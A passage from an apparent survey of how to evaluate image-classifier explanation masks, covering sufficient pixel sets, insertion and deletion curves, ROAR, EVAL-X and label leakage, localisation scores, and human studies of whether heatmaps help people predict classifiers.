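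A sufficient set can also be empty. If masked areas are filled with black and the classifier already labels an all-black image "maze", the smallest sufficient set for a photograph of a maze is empty. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow for this. Before interpreting a very small mask, it is worth running the classifier once on the fill alone to check for this case.

Matching the original confidence takes far more of the image than matching the class. Averaged over three models and three data sets, the sufficient sets from ReX covered about 4% of the image, while complete sets with the original confidence covered about 53%. For the washbasin, the classifier's confidence was higher on the complete set (75.7%) than on the whole photograph (60%), and Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels until 82% of the image was visible to bring it back down. These figures may overstate how much of the image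 the classifier needs. The search adds pixels in a fixed order and by default stops only when the two confidences agree to four decimal places, so it can easily pass the right value and keep adding pixels.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues later altered brain scans that a classifier had labelled healthy until it labelled them as showing a tumour. They took the new pixel values from the explanation of a similar tumour scan. The alterations could be smaller when the values came from complete sets than when they came from sufficient sets. This fits the idea that sufficient sets omit evidence, although a larger set also offers more values to choose from.

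### Confident on pixels that people cannot read

Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. In a 2020 paper, they tested ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16 networks and found that fewer than 5% of an image's pixels can keep a CIFAR-10 network at least 99% confident.

Carter and colleagues' search starts with the whole image. At each step, it tests the effect of hiding each remaining pixel, then hides the one that reduces the classifier's confidence least. For a 32 × 32 image, that takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 runs of the network. A 224 × 224 photograph would take about 1.26 billion, so for ImageNet they use the gradient to rank all the pixels at once and hide many at each step.

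Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image and replaced the rest with the average colour. The networks classified these images as accurately as the whole ones, and their average confidence was higher by 3.5 percentage points for ResNet20, 1.6 for ResNet18 and 1.2 for VGG16. Carter and colleagues also had four participants classify 100 images with 5%, 30% and 50% of the pixels visible, and concluded that people can't make out meaningful features when only 5% are visible.

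The ImageNet results are similar. Carter and colleagues trained and tested new classifiers on images with 90% of the pixels missing, and the classifiers lost little accuracy. The sufficient pixels often lay at the border of the photograph, where there is usually little of the object.

Carter and colleagues also report that misclassified images often have smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found the opposite with ReX, where sets for wrong answers were larger by 2.6% of the image after they allowed for differences between models. The two studies used different images and networks. They also defined sufficiency differently, as Carter and colleagues required high confidence and ReX required only the right class. Neither result is a safe basis for using mask size to detect errors in a new classifier.

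### Fault of the mask or fault of the classifier

If the mask for a trained classifier is scattered, the mask may misrepresent a sensible decision, or the classifier may really rely on strange features. Carter and colleagues favour the second reading. They say they want to "faithfully report the features used by a model", and they argue that the patterns are real regularities in the data because new networks trained on the sparse images do well on sparse test images. Leakage may explain part of that success.

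Carter and colleagues also tested selections made for one network on others. A ResNet18 classified the 5% selections made for it with 94.8% accuracy. On the same selections, a second ResNet18 reached 25.8%, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so the selections contain something that other networks can use. But most of their effect is specific to one trained network, and does not carry over even to another with the same design and training data. They take this to mean that a flexible network can learn many different patterns. The result also fits the first reading, in which the search, like Fong and Vedaldi's, exploited quirks in how one network handles unusual images. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to keep 5% of 1,024 pixels, so there are many selections in which a search could find such quirks.

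The search can also introduce artifacts into the mask. For ResNet20, the selected pixels were concentrated along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues traced this to how their procedure breaks ties between pixels, rather than to the network.

Both readings are partly right. The network is more than 99% confident on about 50 pixels that look like nonsense, which is a weakness anyone can confirm by running it. But the fact that those pixels are enough to produce the classification doesn't show that the network used them to classify the whole photograph.

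Three further tests could strengthen that claim. Hiding the 50 pixels in the otherwise complete photograph shows whether the decision depends on them. Repeating the original test with another fill shows whether the confidence depends on the grey background. Restoring a few neighbouring pixels would reveal any instability like that found in the ladybug. A scattered mask that passes all three tests probably describes a strange classifier accurately. If the class stays the same when the 50 pixels are hidden, the classifier had enough evidence elsewhere, and the mask explains its answer poorly.

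## Scoring a mask

Hiding the selected pixels or trying another fill tests one mask on one image. To compare methods, researchers average a score over thousands of images. Each of the common scores can be high for some misleading masks, but those masks differ from score to score. A tester can start with the scores that need only the existing models, then move to those that need new networks or human annotations.

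### Accuracy on the masked image

The easiest score to compute is the predictor's accuracy on masked images. Low accuracy means that the mask hides something the predictor needs, or that the predictor handles masked images poorly. DiET, a method by Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, reached only 30.62% on ImageNet-9 in experiments by Vandenhirtz and Vogt, who attribute this to slow and unstable training. DiET is a poor classifier of these photographs, but its masks may still show what it used to classify them.

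For an already trained classifier, the tester should compare the classifier's predictions on the masked images with its predictions on the whole images, not with the labels. A classifier that is 90% accurate on both could have changed its prediction on 20% of the images, if it got no image wrong both times.

An even grid and a one-pixel code both achieve high accuracy, so high accuracy shows only that the masked images, including the positions of the shown pixels, contain enough information for this predictor.

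### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion test whether the pixels a method ranks highest have the largest effect on the predictor's answer. Vandenhirtz and Vogt rank pixels by their selection probabilities. For insertion, they start with a black image and add the pixels of the masked image in order of rank. For deletion, they start with the masked image and black out its pixels in the same order. At each step, they count how often the predictor gives the same answer as on the complete masked image. With a good ranking, this frequency rises early during insertion and falls early during deletion.

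The two curves can give opposite results for the same ranking. For the bird classifier whose evidence starts at −2 and rises by 3 for each visible part, inserting any one part restores the answer "bird", but deletion has to remove all three parts before the answer changes. The ranking therefore looks perfect on insertion and as bad as possible on deletion. If the evidence starts at −8, the results are reversed. The order of the parts makes no difference in either case, so the curves partly describe the classifier rather than the ranking. They are safest for comparing several rankings of the same classifier, with a random ranking as a control.

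In Vandenhirtz and Vogt's plots, P2P's insertion curves rise much faster than the other methods', and its deletion curves fall steeply. They conclude that P2P's selected regions are the actual reasons for its predictions. COMET does much worse, which fits the earlier finding that it uses dimmed pixels.

Some of P2P's lead comes from the design of the test. P2P's masks are binary, so once every selected pixel is back, the predictor receives the same masked image it started from and must give the same answer. A random binary mask would also reach 100% at that point, provided the black matches the fill used for hidden pixels. COMET's soft mask may not reach 100%, because the dimmed pixels are still missing. Only the part of the curve before that point can show that P2P ranks regions well.

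P2P also selects a smaller part of an easy image, so on some images it may recover its answer from 10% of the pixels. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt gave all images masks of the same size, P2P did worse at low percentages. The methods also use different predictors, and P2P's was trained with size limits as low as 5%, which may help it with nearly black images.

Black pixels can change a network's prediction simply because it wasn't trained to handle them. Vandenhirtz and Vogt argue that this doesn't explain their results. If a network handles black areas poorly, its prediction should change quickly during deletion and recover slowly during insertion. But P2P did well on both tests and COMET did badly on both. COMET's deletion curve is useful evidence because it shows that the prediction often stayed the same after the pixels COMET ranked highest were removed, while the dimmed pixels remained.

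The insertion and deletion curves compare a predictor's outputs with each other, so they don't measure whether its predictions are correct. DiET, for example, had low accuracy, but its selections explained its own predictions well. A predictor that called every image a dog would have a perfect insertion curve but a poor deletion curve, because its prediction would be the same no matter which pixels were shown.

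Neither the insertion curve nor the deletion curve detects a mask that encodes the answer in its choice of pixels. When L2X selects a single pixel per digit, inserting that pixel restores the answer immediately, and deleting it changes the answer for most digits, so both curves look nearly ideal.

### Retraining after removing pixels

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid testing a network on kinds of images it never trained on. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour. At each level, it trains five new networks from scratch. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels are informative.

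Hooker and colleagues used artificial lists of 16 numbers, only four of them informative, to show the benefit of retraining. They tried the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless numbers first. When they removed numbers in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 useless numbers were gone.

In tests on three collections of photographs, the basic heatmap methods, including plain gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which each combine many heatmaps of noisy copies of the same image, clearly beat it. The tests take a lot of computation, because 18 rankings at five levels with five repeats require 450 trained networks for each collection.

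Jethani and colleagues object to retraining because the new network trains on images already masked by the method under test, so it can learn to predict the label from which patches are shown. Suppose a selector shows the top left patch of every dog and the bottom right patch of every cat. A new network trained on only these patches will always be right, because the patch's position reveals the label in both the training and test images.

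Hooker and colleagues' version removes the selected patches, leaving holes whose positions still reveal the class. Accuracy therefore stays high, and ROAR correctly gives this selector a poor score. But a mask that selects real evidence can get a poor score for the same reason. If it covers exactly the dog, removing those patches leaves a dog-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise.

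Accuracy also stays high if the remaining pixels contain the same information as the removed ones. Hooker and colleagues therefore test several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of that information is removed. The test is also limited because the new network may rely on different pixels from the network being explained.

Later work found that ROAR favours smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods with smooth maps did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than the paper's own method, InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps brought it roughly level with them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both ROAR and a related score, ROAD.

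Redundancy may explain this, because removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that carry similar information, while removing a compact area takes out the neighbours too. ROAR may therefore score a region mask above a pixel mask even if both select equally good evidence.

### An evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' evaluator, EVAL-X, never trains on the masks it has to judge. Its objective is

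maximise the average of log q(y | xᵣ)

where q is the evaluator and r is a random mask that shows each unit with probability one half. This is exactly how REAL-X trains its predictor, and it stops the evaluator from learning a code for the same reason. After training, the evaluator classifies the test images from the pixels that each method selected. One evaluator can score any number of methods, while ROAR needs new networks for each one.

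The table gives the results on handwritten digits. The last column is the evaluator's ranking score, which is 0.5 if the evaluator guesses and 1 if it always ranks images of a digit above images of other digits.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X | Ranking score of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 0.989 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 0.561 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 0.883 |
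| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 0.899 |

The four methods score within about three points of each other when each is evaluated with its own predictor, and L2X scores highest. When they are evaluated with EVAL-X, L2X scores lowest by a wide margin, which reveals its one-pixel code.

INVASE's fall from 93.1% to 50.3% is harder to interpret because its selections were much the same for every digit. If they were identical, the mask would carry no information about the label, and INVASE's predictor would have reached 93.1% from pixel brightness alone. EVAL-X should then have done about as well, so its 50.3% would reflect a weakness in the evaluator, which was trained on images with about half their pixels visible. Alternatively, small differences between the masks could encode the label. A tester could distinguish these explanations by training a new predictor on images that all show the same pixels,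 the ones INVASE selects most often. A fixed mask can't leak the label, so high accuracy would point to a weak evaluator.

Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on their lists of eleven numbers, which are short enough that they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible masks. EVAL-X's ranking scores were always lower than those of the separate models, by up to 0.027 on the first data set and up to 0.005 on the other two, but the order of the methods was nearly the same. This result is reassuring for inputs of eleven numbers, but the same check is infeasible for images of 784 pixels because it would require training 2^784 models.

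A high EVAL-X score is also weaker evidence for REAL-X than for another method, because REAL-X trains its selector to score well with a predictor trained the same way as EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues warn against using EVAL-X to choose settings for a method that trains its two networks together. The best solution for such a method is to encode the class in the mask, so choosing settings by EVAL-X score would in effect select a run whose training had failed.

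EVAL-X normally learns from the true labels, so it measures what the shown pixels reveal about the label. To score masks for a trained classifier, the tester can train EVAL-X on that classifier's answers instead. The score then measures how well the shown pixels predict the classifier's answer, but a high score doesn't prove that the classifier used those pixels.

### Leaking masks that score well

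In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) examine whether these scores rank masks that don't leak the label above masks that do. They call a selector that leaks the label "encoding", and their definition is essentially the same as Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition of label leakage.

Puli and colleagues define two standards for a score. A score detects encoding weakly if no encoding selector can achieve the best possible value, and strongly if every non-encoding selector scores higher than every encoding one. They prove that ROAR meets neither standard and that EVAL-X meets only the weak one. The weak standard offers little protection in practice because most masks have a size limit, and the best possible value may be unattainable within that limit.

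The test images are made of four patches. The two left patches have a colour, blue or red, and each right patch is a photograph of a dog or a cat. If the colour is blue, the upper animal determines the label, and if it is red, the lower animal does. A faithful explanation therefore has to show both the colour and the deciding animal. Higher is better for all three scores in the table. The ROAR score is the loss of the retrained network, and 0.69 is the loss from guessing.

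| What the mask shows | Encoding | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the deciding animal | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right patch | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position stands for the answer | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the answer | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The deciding animal without the colour | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

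ROAR does not distinguish the last two selectors from the honest one in the first row. Once the deciding animal is removed, neither the colour nor the other animal predicts the label, so the new network performs at chance whether or not the mask included the colour.

EVAL-X detects the position code but ranks the last two selectors above the one that always shows the bottom right patch, which leaks nothing. A simplified calculation shows why, assuming that colours and animals are all equally common and independent, and that the evaluator recognises animals perfectly. When the evaluator receives only a dog, it gives the label "dog" a probability of 75%, because that patch determines the label half the time and matches it by chance in half of the other cases. If the selector always shows the animal that determines the label, the evaluator is right every time, and its average log-probability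 is log 0.75 = −0.29. If the selector always shows the bottom right patch, the evaluator is right 75% of the time and the average is −0.56. The leaking selector scores higher because it uses the hidden colour to choose a patch that agrees with the label. EVAL-X would miss the leak in the earlier ten-patch example for the same reason.

REAL-X behaves as this calculation predicts. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it showed the deciding animal without the colour on every image in the data set. In Jethani and colleagues' tests, which penalised it for each number shown and set no fixed limit, it had always shown the switch. A strict size limit can therefore bring back a fault that REAL-X otherwise avoids.

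STRIPE-X is Puli and colleagues' own score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × the average information that y and "the selector chose this mask" give about each other, once the shown values are known

To estimate the second term, they train a network to predict from the shown values, and sometimes also the label, whether the selector would choose this mask. In the simplified example, the upper patch is a dog, and the selector shows it half the time. Given the label "dog", that probability rises to two thirds. Given the label "cat", it falls to zero, because a blue image would have had the label "dog". Since the label helps predict the selector's choice, the choice reveals something about the label.

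Puli and colleagues prove that STRIPE-X meets the strong standard for a large enough α. They set α to 20, and every encoding selector in the table scores below −0.69, the score of an evaluator that gets no information from the mask. If the estimate is poor, however, a large α can wrongly penalize a selector that doesn't leak, and a small α can fail to rule out one that does. The image experiment had only a few possible masks. In P2P, each photograph has its own set of about 100 regions, so the same mask rarely occurs twice and the choice of mask would be very hard to predict.

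EVAL-X is also easy to exploit on purpose. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) explained movie review classifications using nothing from the classifier except its predictions. One method chose words by how strongly each is associated with the predicted label. With ten words per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7%, too high for it to flag the selection as a code. The chosen words do suggest the label, but the classifier may have ignored them. The equivalent for images would be to show whiskers whenever the classifier predicts "cat".

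### Localisation

Computing localisation scores requires an outline of the labelled object in every image. The score is the share of the shown pixels that lie on the object, so a mask of one pixel scores 100% if that pixel is on the object. Leaving out most of the object therefore doesn't lower the score. Vandenhirtz and Vogt intend this, because a minimal mask shouldn't have to cover the whole object.

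The score depends on the size of the mask. On ImageNet-9, P2P's localisation is 69.25% when its masks show 30% of the image and 77.97% when they show 15%. Comparisons are fair only between masks of similar size, so Vandenhirtz and Vogt set the other methods to match P2P. A mask larger than the object also cannot score 100%. The objects in COCO-10 cover about 25% of the image on average, while the masks show about 40%. If every image matched these averages, even a mask that covered the whole object would score only about 64%, so P2P's 47.01% on COCO-10 is better than it looks.

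A more serious problem is that localisation assumes the classifier relies on the object. Lee (2022), in a lecture at the University of Washington, points out that scores of this kind test the model and the explanation together, so a poor result may be the model's fault. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A mask that correctly shows the water will score lower than a false one that shows the boat and hides the classifier's fault. A mask can also score poorly because it shows a useful clue that the annotators didn't know about.

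### Labelling the same kind of picture by object or by scene

BAM, whose images show objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, avoids this problem. The label is the pasted object in one version and the scene in the other. Vandenhirtz and Vogt say that no other part of the picture helps with the label, so the correct place for the mask is known. A random mask would have 22.94% of its pixels on the object and 77.06% on the scene.

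| Method | Accuracy, object | Localisation, object | Accuracy, scene | Localisation, scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | – | 22.94% | – | 77.06% |
| P2P | 88.92% | 83.02% | 91.93% | 98.18% |
| COMET | 89.33% | 82.88% | 90.94% | 98.49% |
| REAL-X | 82.62% | 71.19% | 85.49% | 95.15% |

All three methods move their masks from the object to the scene when the label changes. The scene scores are much higher, but so is chance. Dividing each score's gain over chance by the largest possible gain makes the two versions comparable. For P2P on the object, this gives (83.02 − 22.94) / (100 − 22.94) = 78%.

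| Method | Share of possible gain, object | Share of possible gain, scene |
|---|---|---|
| P2P | 78% | 92% |
| COMET | 78% | 93% |
| REAL-X | 63% | 79% |

REAL-X's 95.15% on the scene thus turns out to be about as good as P2P's 83.02% on the object.

BAM also shows how badly ordinary localisation can go wrong when a tester assumes that the object always matters. Scoring the scene masks by how much of them lies on the object would give P2P 1.82% and a random mask 22.94%, although P2P's masks are almost entirely in the right place.

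Even a perfect BAM score doesn't show that the predictor uses what the mask highlights. COMET localises as well as P2P in both versions, but its inverted mask is at least as accurate as the original. BAM also doesn't rule out a code, because a selector could show only parts of the object and still encode the class in which part it shows.

### Three controls on one table

Controls matter as much as the scores. Vandenhirtz and Vogt's ImageNet-9 results, with masks that show about 30% of each image, are a good example.

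| Method | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| P2P | 94.42% | 69.25% |
| COMET | 94.12% | 63.73% |
| REAL-X | 89.31% | 56.13% |

A reader might conclude from this table alone that all three methods find the labelled object, that the high accuracy of P2P and COMET shows they select the important pixels, and that the predictions of these two methods come mostly from the object.

A random mask has a localisation score of 38.52%. The first conclusion still holds against this baseline, although the scores look more modest. P2P achieves 50% of the possible gain over chance, COMET 41% and REAL-X 29%. P2P's localisation score is 5.5 points higher than COMET's, and the standard deviations over ten runs are 1.1 and 2.0 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck.

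This doesn't make P2P's masks truer than REAL-X's, since the two methods use different predictors and REAL-X's predictor may rely more on the background. The BAM results help address this concern because P2P also leads REAL-X on those pictures, where the irrelevant part contains no useful clues.

**Even grid.** A predictor trained on a grid of evenly spaced pixels is 93.89% accurate, and one trained on whole images is 94.45% accurate. P2P is only half a point above the grid. The second conclusion therefore fails, since a mask that ignores the image does almost as well. Prediction is harder with P2P's masks, though, because they hide whole regions, while the grid keeps pixels from every part of the image. This suggests that P2P's choice of regions matters, but only a control with random regions could confirm it, and that control is missing.

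REAL-X does 4.6 points worse than the grid. This doesn't prove that it selects poor evidence, because its predictor was trained on random masks, while the grid's predictor was trained on the grid. Vandenhirtz and Vogt also suspect that REAL-X's predictor can't adapt to the structured masks its selector produces.

With its mask inverted, COMET is still 94.27% accurate, but its localisation falls to 24.23%. Its accuracy therefore doesn't depend on highlighting the object, so the third conclusion doesn't hold for COMET. Without this row, COMET would look almost as good as P2P.

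P2P has no inverted row, and adding one would not be very informative because the inverted mask would still show about 70% of the image, including the rest of the object. The better argument for P2P is that its predictor receives only black in place of the hidden regions. On average, 69% of the visible area lies on the object. The rest may be useful context or regions the predictor didn't need, and localisation doesn't distinguish between the two.

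None of the three controls tests whether the choice of regions encodes the answer, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt report no EVAL-X score for P2P. A tester could train an evaluator on random sets of superpixels, including many small sets, and then give it P2P's selections. If the evaluator scored close to 94%, the contents of the regions would be enough to give the answer, and P2P would not need a code. If it scored much lower, the tester would have to check how well the evaluator handles random selections of the same size before attributing the low score to P2P, as the INVASE result shows.

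## Testing whether people can use the mask

An evaluator such as EVAL-X can show that the selected regions contain enough information to classify the image, but not that a person learns anything from them. Researchers need participants to test that, and the results depend heavily on the question the researchers ask.

### Liking a mask, naming the class and predicting the classifier

The classifier from the last section recognises boats by the water around them. If researchers asked people how convincing they found each mask, most would probably prefer the false one that shows the boat. If researchers instead showed people only the selected part and asked what the picture is of, the false mask would again do better, because it is easier to recognise a boat from its hull than from the water around it.

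Researchers could also show people several photographs with the masks and the classifier's answers, then ask them to predict its answer for a new photograph, such as a boat on a trailer. Someone who has seen masks that show water may expect a mistake, while someone who has seen masks that show boats won't. Only this test compares what people believe about the classifier with what it does. People would like a mask just as much, and name the class from it just as well, even if the classifier had used none of the pixels shown.

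The test should include many images that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, people can predict 95% of its answers just by naming the object themselves. The mask must also be hidden while people make their predictions. Otherwise, with L2X's one-pixel code, people could learn which pixel stands for a 3 and read the answer off every new mask without learning anything about how to recognise a 3. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) hides the explanations during the test for this reason.

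### What the radiologists ranked

Jethani and colleagues asked two expert radiologists to judge selections on 50 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw selections from four methods in random order. They judged which ones gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart and ranked all four, with ties allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

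The preference for REAL-X was very consistent. Its average rank of 1.08 over 100 rankings means it came first, alone or tied, at least 92 times. Its selections lay around the edges of the heart, which doctors use to compare the heart's width with the chest's.

Jethani and colleagues asked the radiologists whether the selection was enough for a diagnosis, though, and it can be enough for a radiologist even if the classifier didn't use it. The radiologists gave opinions rather than diagnoses, so the ranking doesn't show how often they would have diagnosed patients correctly from the masked X-rays. Jethani and colleagues also didn't match how much of the X-ray each method showed. They set the budget or penalty separately for each method, and a selection that shows more of the X-ray will tend to seem more sufficient.

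The radiologists ranked the other three methods in the opposite order from EVAL-X accuracy. But L2X beat BASE-X on EVAL-X accuracy by only seven of the 300 test X-rays, which could easily be chance.

Jethani and colleagues also say that people generally find smooth segments easier to interpret than disjoint pixels, and they give their own digit masks as an example. They didn't test this claim and left smoother selections to future work. The radiologists' ranking doesn't test the claim either, because all four methods selected 16 × 16 super-pixels.

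### Spotting a wrong answer

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. Everyone received the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also received one of these aids:

- a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a common method that enlarges a coarse map from one of the network's last layers
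- an extremal perturbation map, made by adding up four of the smooth masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, which cover 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image
- a map from a separate network that marks the most eye-catching object and has no connection to the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs with the same label

| What people received besides the label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
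|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map, so they did about as well with a map that did not depend on the classifier as with maps meant to explain it. On dog breeds, people with extremal perturbation maps, the closest thing in the study to selection masks, did significantly worse than people with no map. Nguyen and colleagues note that heatmaps of dogs often mark a large part of the body without pinpointing a distinguishing feature.

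All these accuracies are low given the mix of images. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were photographs the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dogs.

The results look better when Nguyen and colleagues leave out the altered images and weight the rest by how often they occur in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts any label with at least 55% confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People shown only the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and people shown a heatmap were right up to 88.77% of the time. On natural dog photographs, however, people shown heatmaps did worse than a similar rule.

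Eleven machine learning experts did the same task. The five given Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%, and the six given similar photographs averaged 76.67%. The groups are very small, but the results don't suggest that expertise makes heatmaps more useful.

The task measures whether people make better decisions, which depends as much on their own knowledge as on the map. A person can reject the label "lorikeet" because they can see the bird isn't one, without knowing why the classifier assigned that label.

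In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tried to limit the effect of such knowledge by using bird species that few people can tell apart and hiding the class names. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed incorrect predictions nearly as often as correct ones (67.2% compared with 72.4%).

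In another task, people saw four heatmaps for the same photograph, one for each of four possible classes. They had to choose the correct class and the class the classifier had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Besides Grad-CAM, the table includes BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

| Question and images | Grad-CAM, classifier right | Grad-CAM, classifier wrong | BagNet, classifier right | BagNet, classifier wrong |
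|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Classifier's answer, birds | 69.2% | 53.6% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Correct class, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 38.4% | 26.0% |
| Classifier's answer, ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The BagNet results show that an explanation can be faithful by construction and still be of little use to a reader. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so the heatmaps contained the answer when people were asked what it had predicted. When BagNet was wrong about a bird, people found that answer only 30.0% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that the four heatmaps look alike to the human eye.

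People also judged their own understanding poorly. They rated it 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after learning their scores. Even so, they would choose a classifier without explanations over one with explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 points more accurate.

Both teams compared their results with localisation scores, which measure how well a heatmap covers the labelled object. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was never above 0.22. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores and how confident people were in a prediction. A high localisation score is therefore poor evidence that a map will help people.

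### Predicting the classifier without the explanation in view

Colin and colleagues carried out the stricter test with 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants received heatmaps while they studied. Others received none, and a control group received maps of eye-catching areas that had nothing to do with the classifier. Each participant took part in only one condition. The score is

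utility = accuracy of people who studied with explanations / accuracy of people who studied without them

combined over the three sessions, so 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

The test used three pairs of classes. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two families of leaves that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third was an ordinary ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the animals, half of the classifiers' answers shown were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.

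| Explanation while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from noisy copies of an image, and Occlusion hides one part of the image at a time. On images of huskies and wolves, SmoothGrad, Occlusion and Grad-CAM all helped people predict the classifier's answers significantly better than they could with no explanation. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. They had learned from these maps that the classifier relied on the background.

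In the fox task, none of the six methods tested made a significant difference. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the heatmap marks the ear on both foxes, the reader still doesn't know whether the classifier relies on the ear's shape, length or colour. Across the three tasks, the methods helped less when the marked areas of the two classes looked more alike. This fits the explanation, but with only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could be responsible. A selection mask that shows an ear would have the same limitation.

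Colin and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps that were more faithful, as measured by deletion curves, were more useful. They found no positive relationship, and if anything a weak negative one.

Their results on visual complexity are more relevant to scattered masks. They estimated each heatmap's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG. On huskies and wolves, the simplest maps were the most useful. On the leaves there was no clear pattern, and the plain gradient, which scores every pixel separately, was among the best methods and significantly better than no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues had dropped the same kind of map after a pilot study because it was too noisy to be useful. The results for the two tasks probably differ because a coarse map is enough to point out a snowy background, while veins and leaf edges need fine detail. If so, compact explanations aren't always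 easier to learn from. But the six heatmap methods differ in much more than complexity, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

### Studies from 2026

Several newer studies still measure how much people like the explanations. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people mark the parts of an artwork they consider relevant to a class such as "convex mirror", then rank seven heatmaps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rate gradient maps from three versions of a classifier, one of them trained to give smoother maps. They say whether each map gives enough information to understand the decision and whether they trust the classifier. Because the smoother maps come from a different classifier, even a clear preference for them couldn't be attributed to smoothness alone.

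Other studies test whether people can read an explanation. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants match a highlighted concept to candidates from the same class and describe it in a word or two. If different people describe it similarly, the concept is readable, but the classifier may not use it the way they imagine. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people look at a heatmap of a picture with at least two objects and say which class the model is focusing on. The question is about the model, but people answer it while looking at the heatmap.

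Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, come closest to comparing units of selection fairly. Their method scores connected shapes, found from the image's brightness, instead of pixels or superpixels. In a study with 43 people, they showed only the most important shape in each photograph or, for three rival methods, the highest-scoring pixels covering exactly the same area. Participants chose the object from four classes or answered "not sure". They also saw all four heatmaps beside the whole photograph and picked the one or two that explained it best.

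| Method | Object named correctly | Chosen as best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not given |

The same participants named the object most often with Grad-CAM but seldom chose it as the best explanation, so people can prefer one method and still name the object more often with another. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class, but their statistical test shows only that the four methods differ, and Grad-CAM did slightly better than MorphoSHAP.

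They call the naming task "forward simulation", which usually means predicting a model's output, but the question was "What is this object?". A person can answer correctly whatever the classifier predicted. The equal areas make the comparison much fairer than the radiologists' ranking, but each method also selected a different part of the photograph, so a higher score could come from a better-shaped selection or from a more recognisable part of the object.

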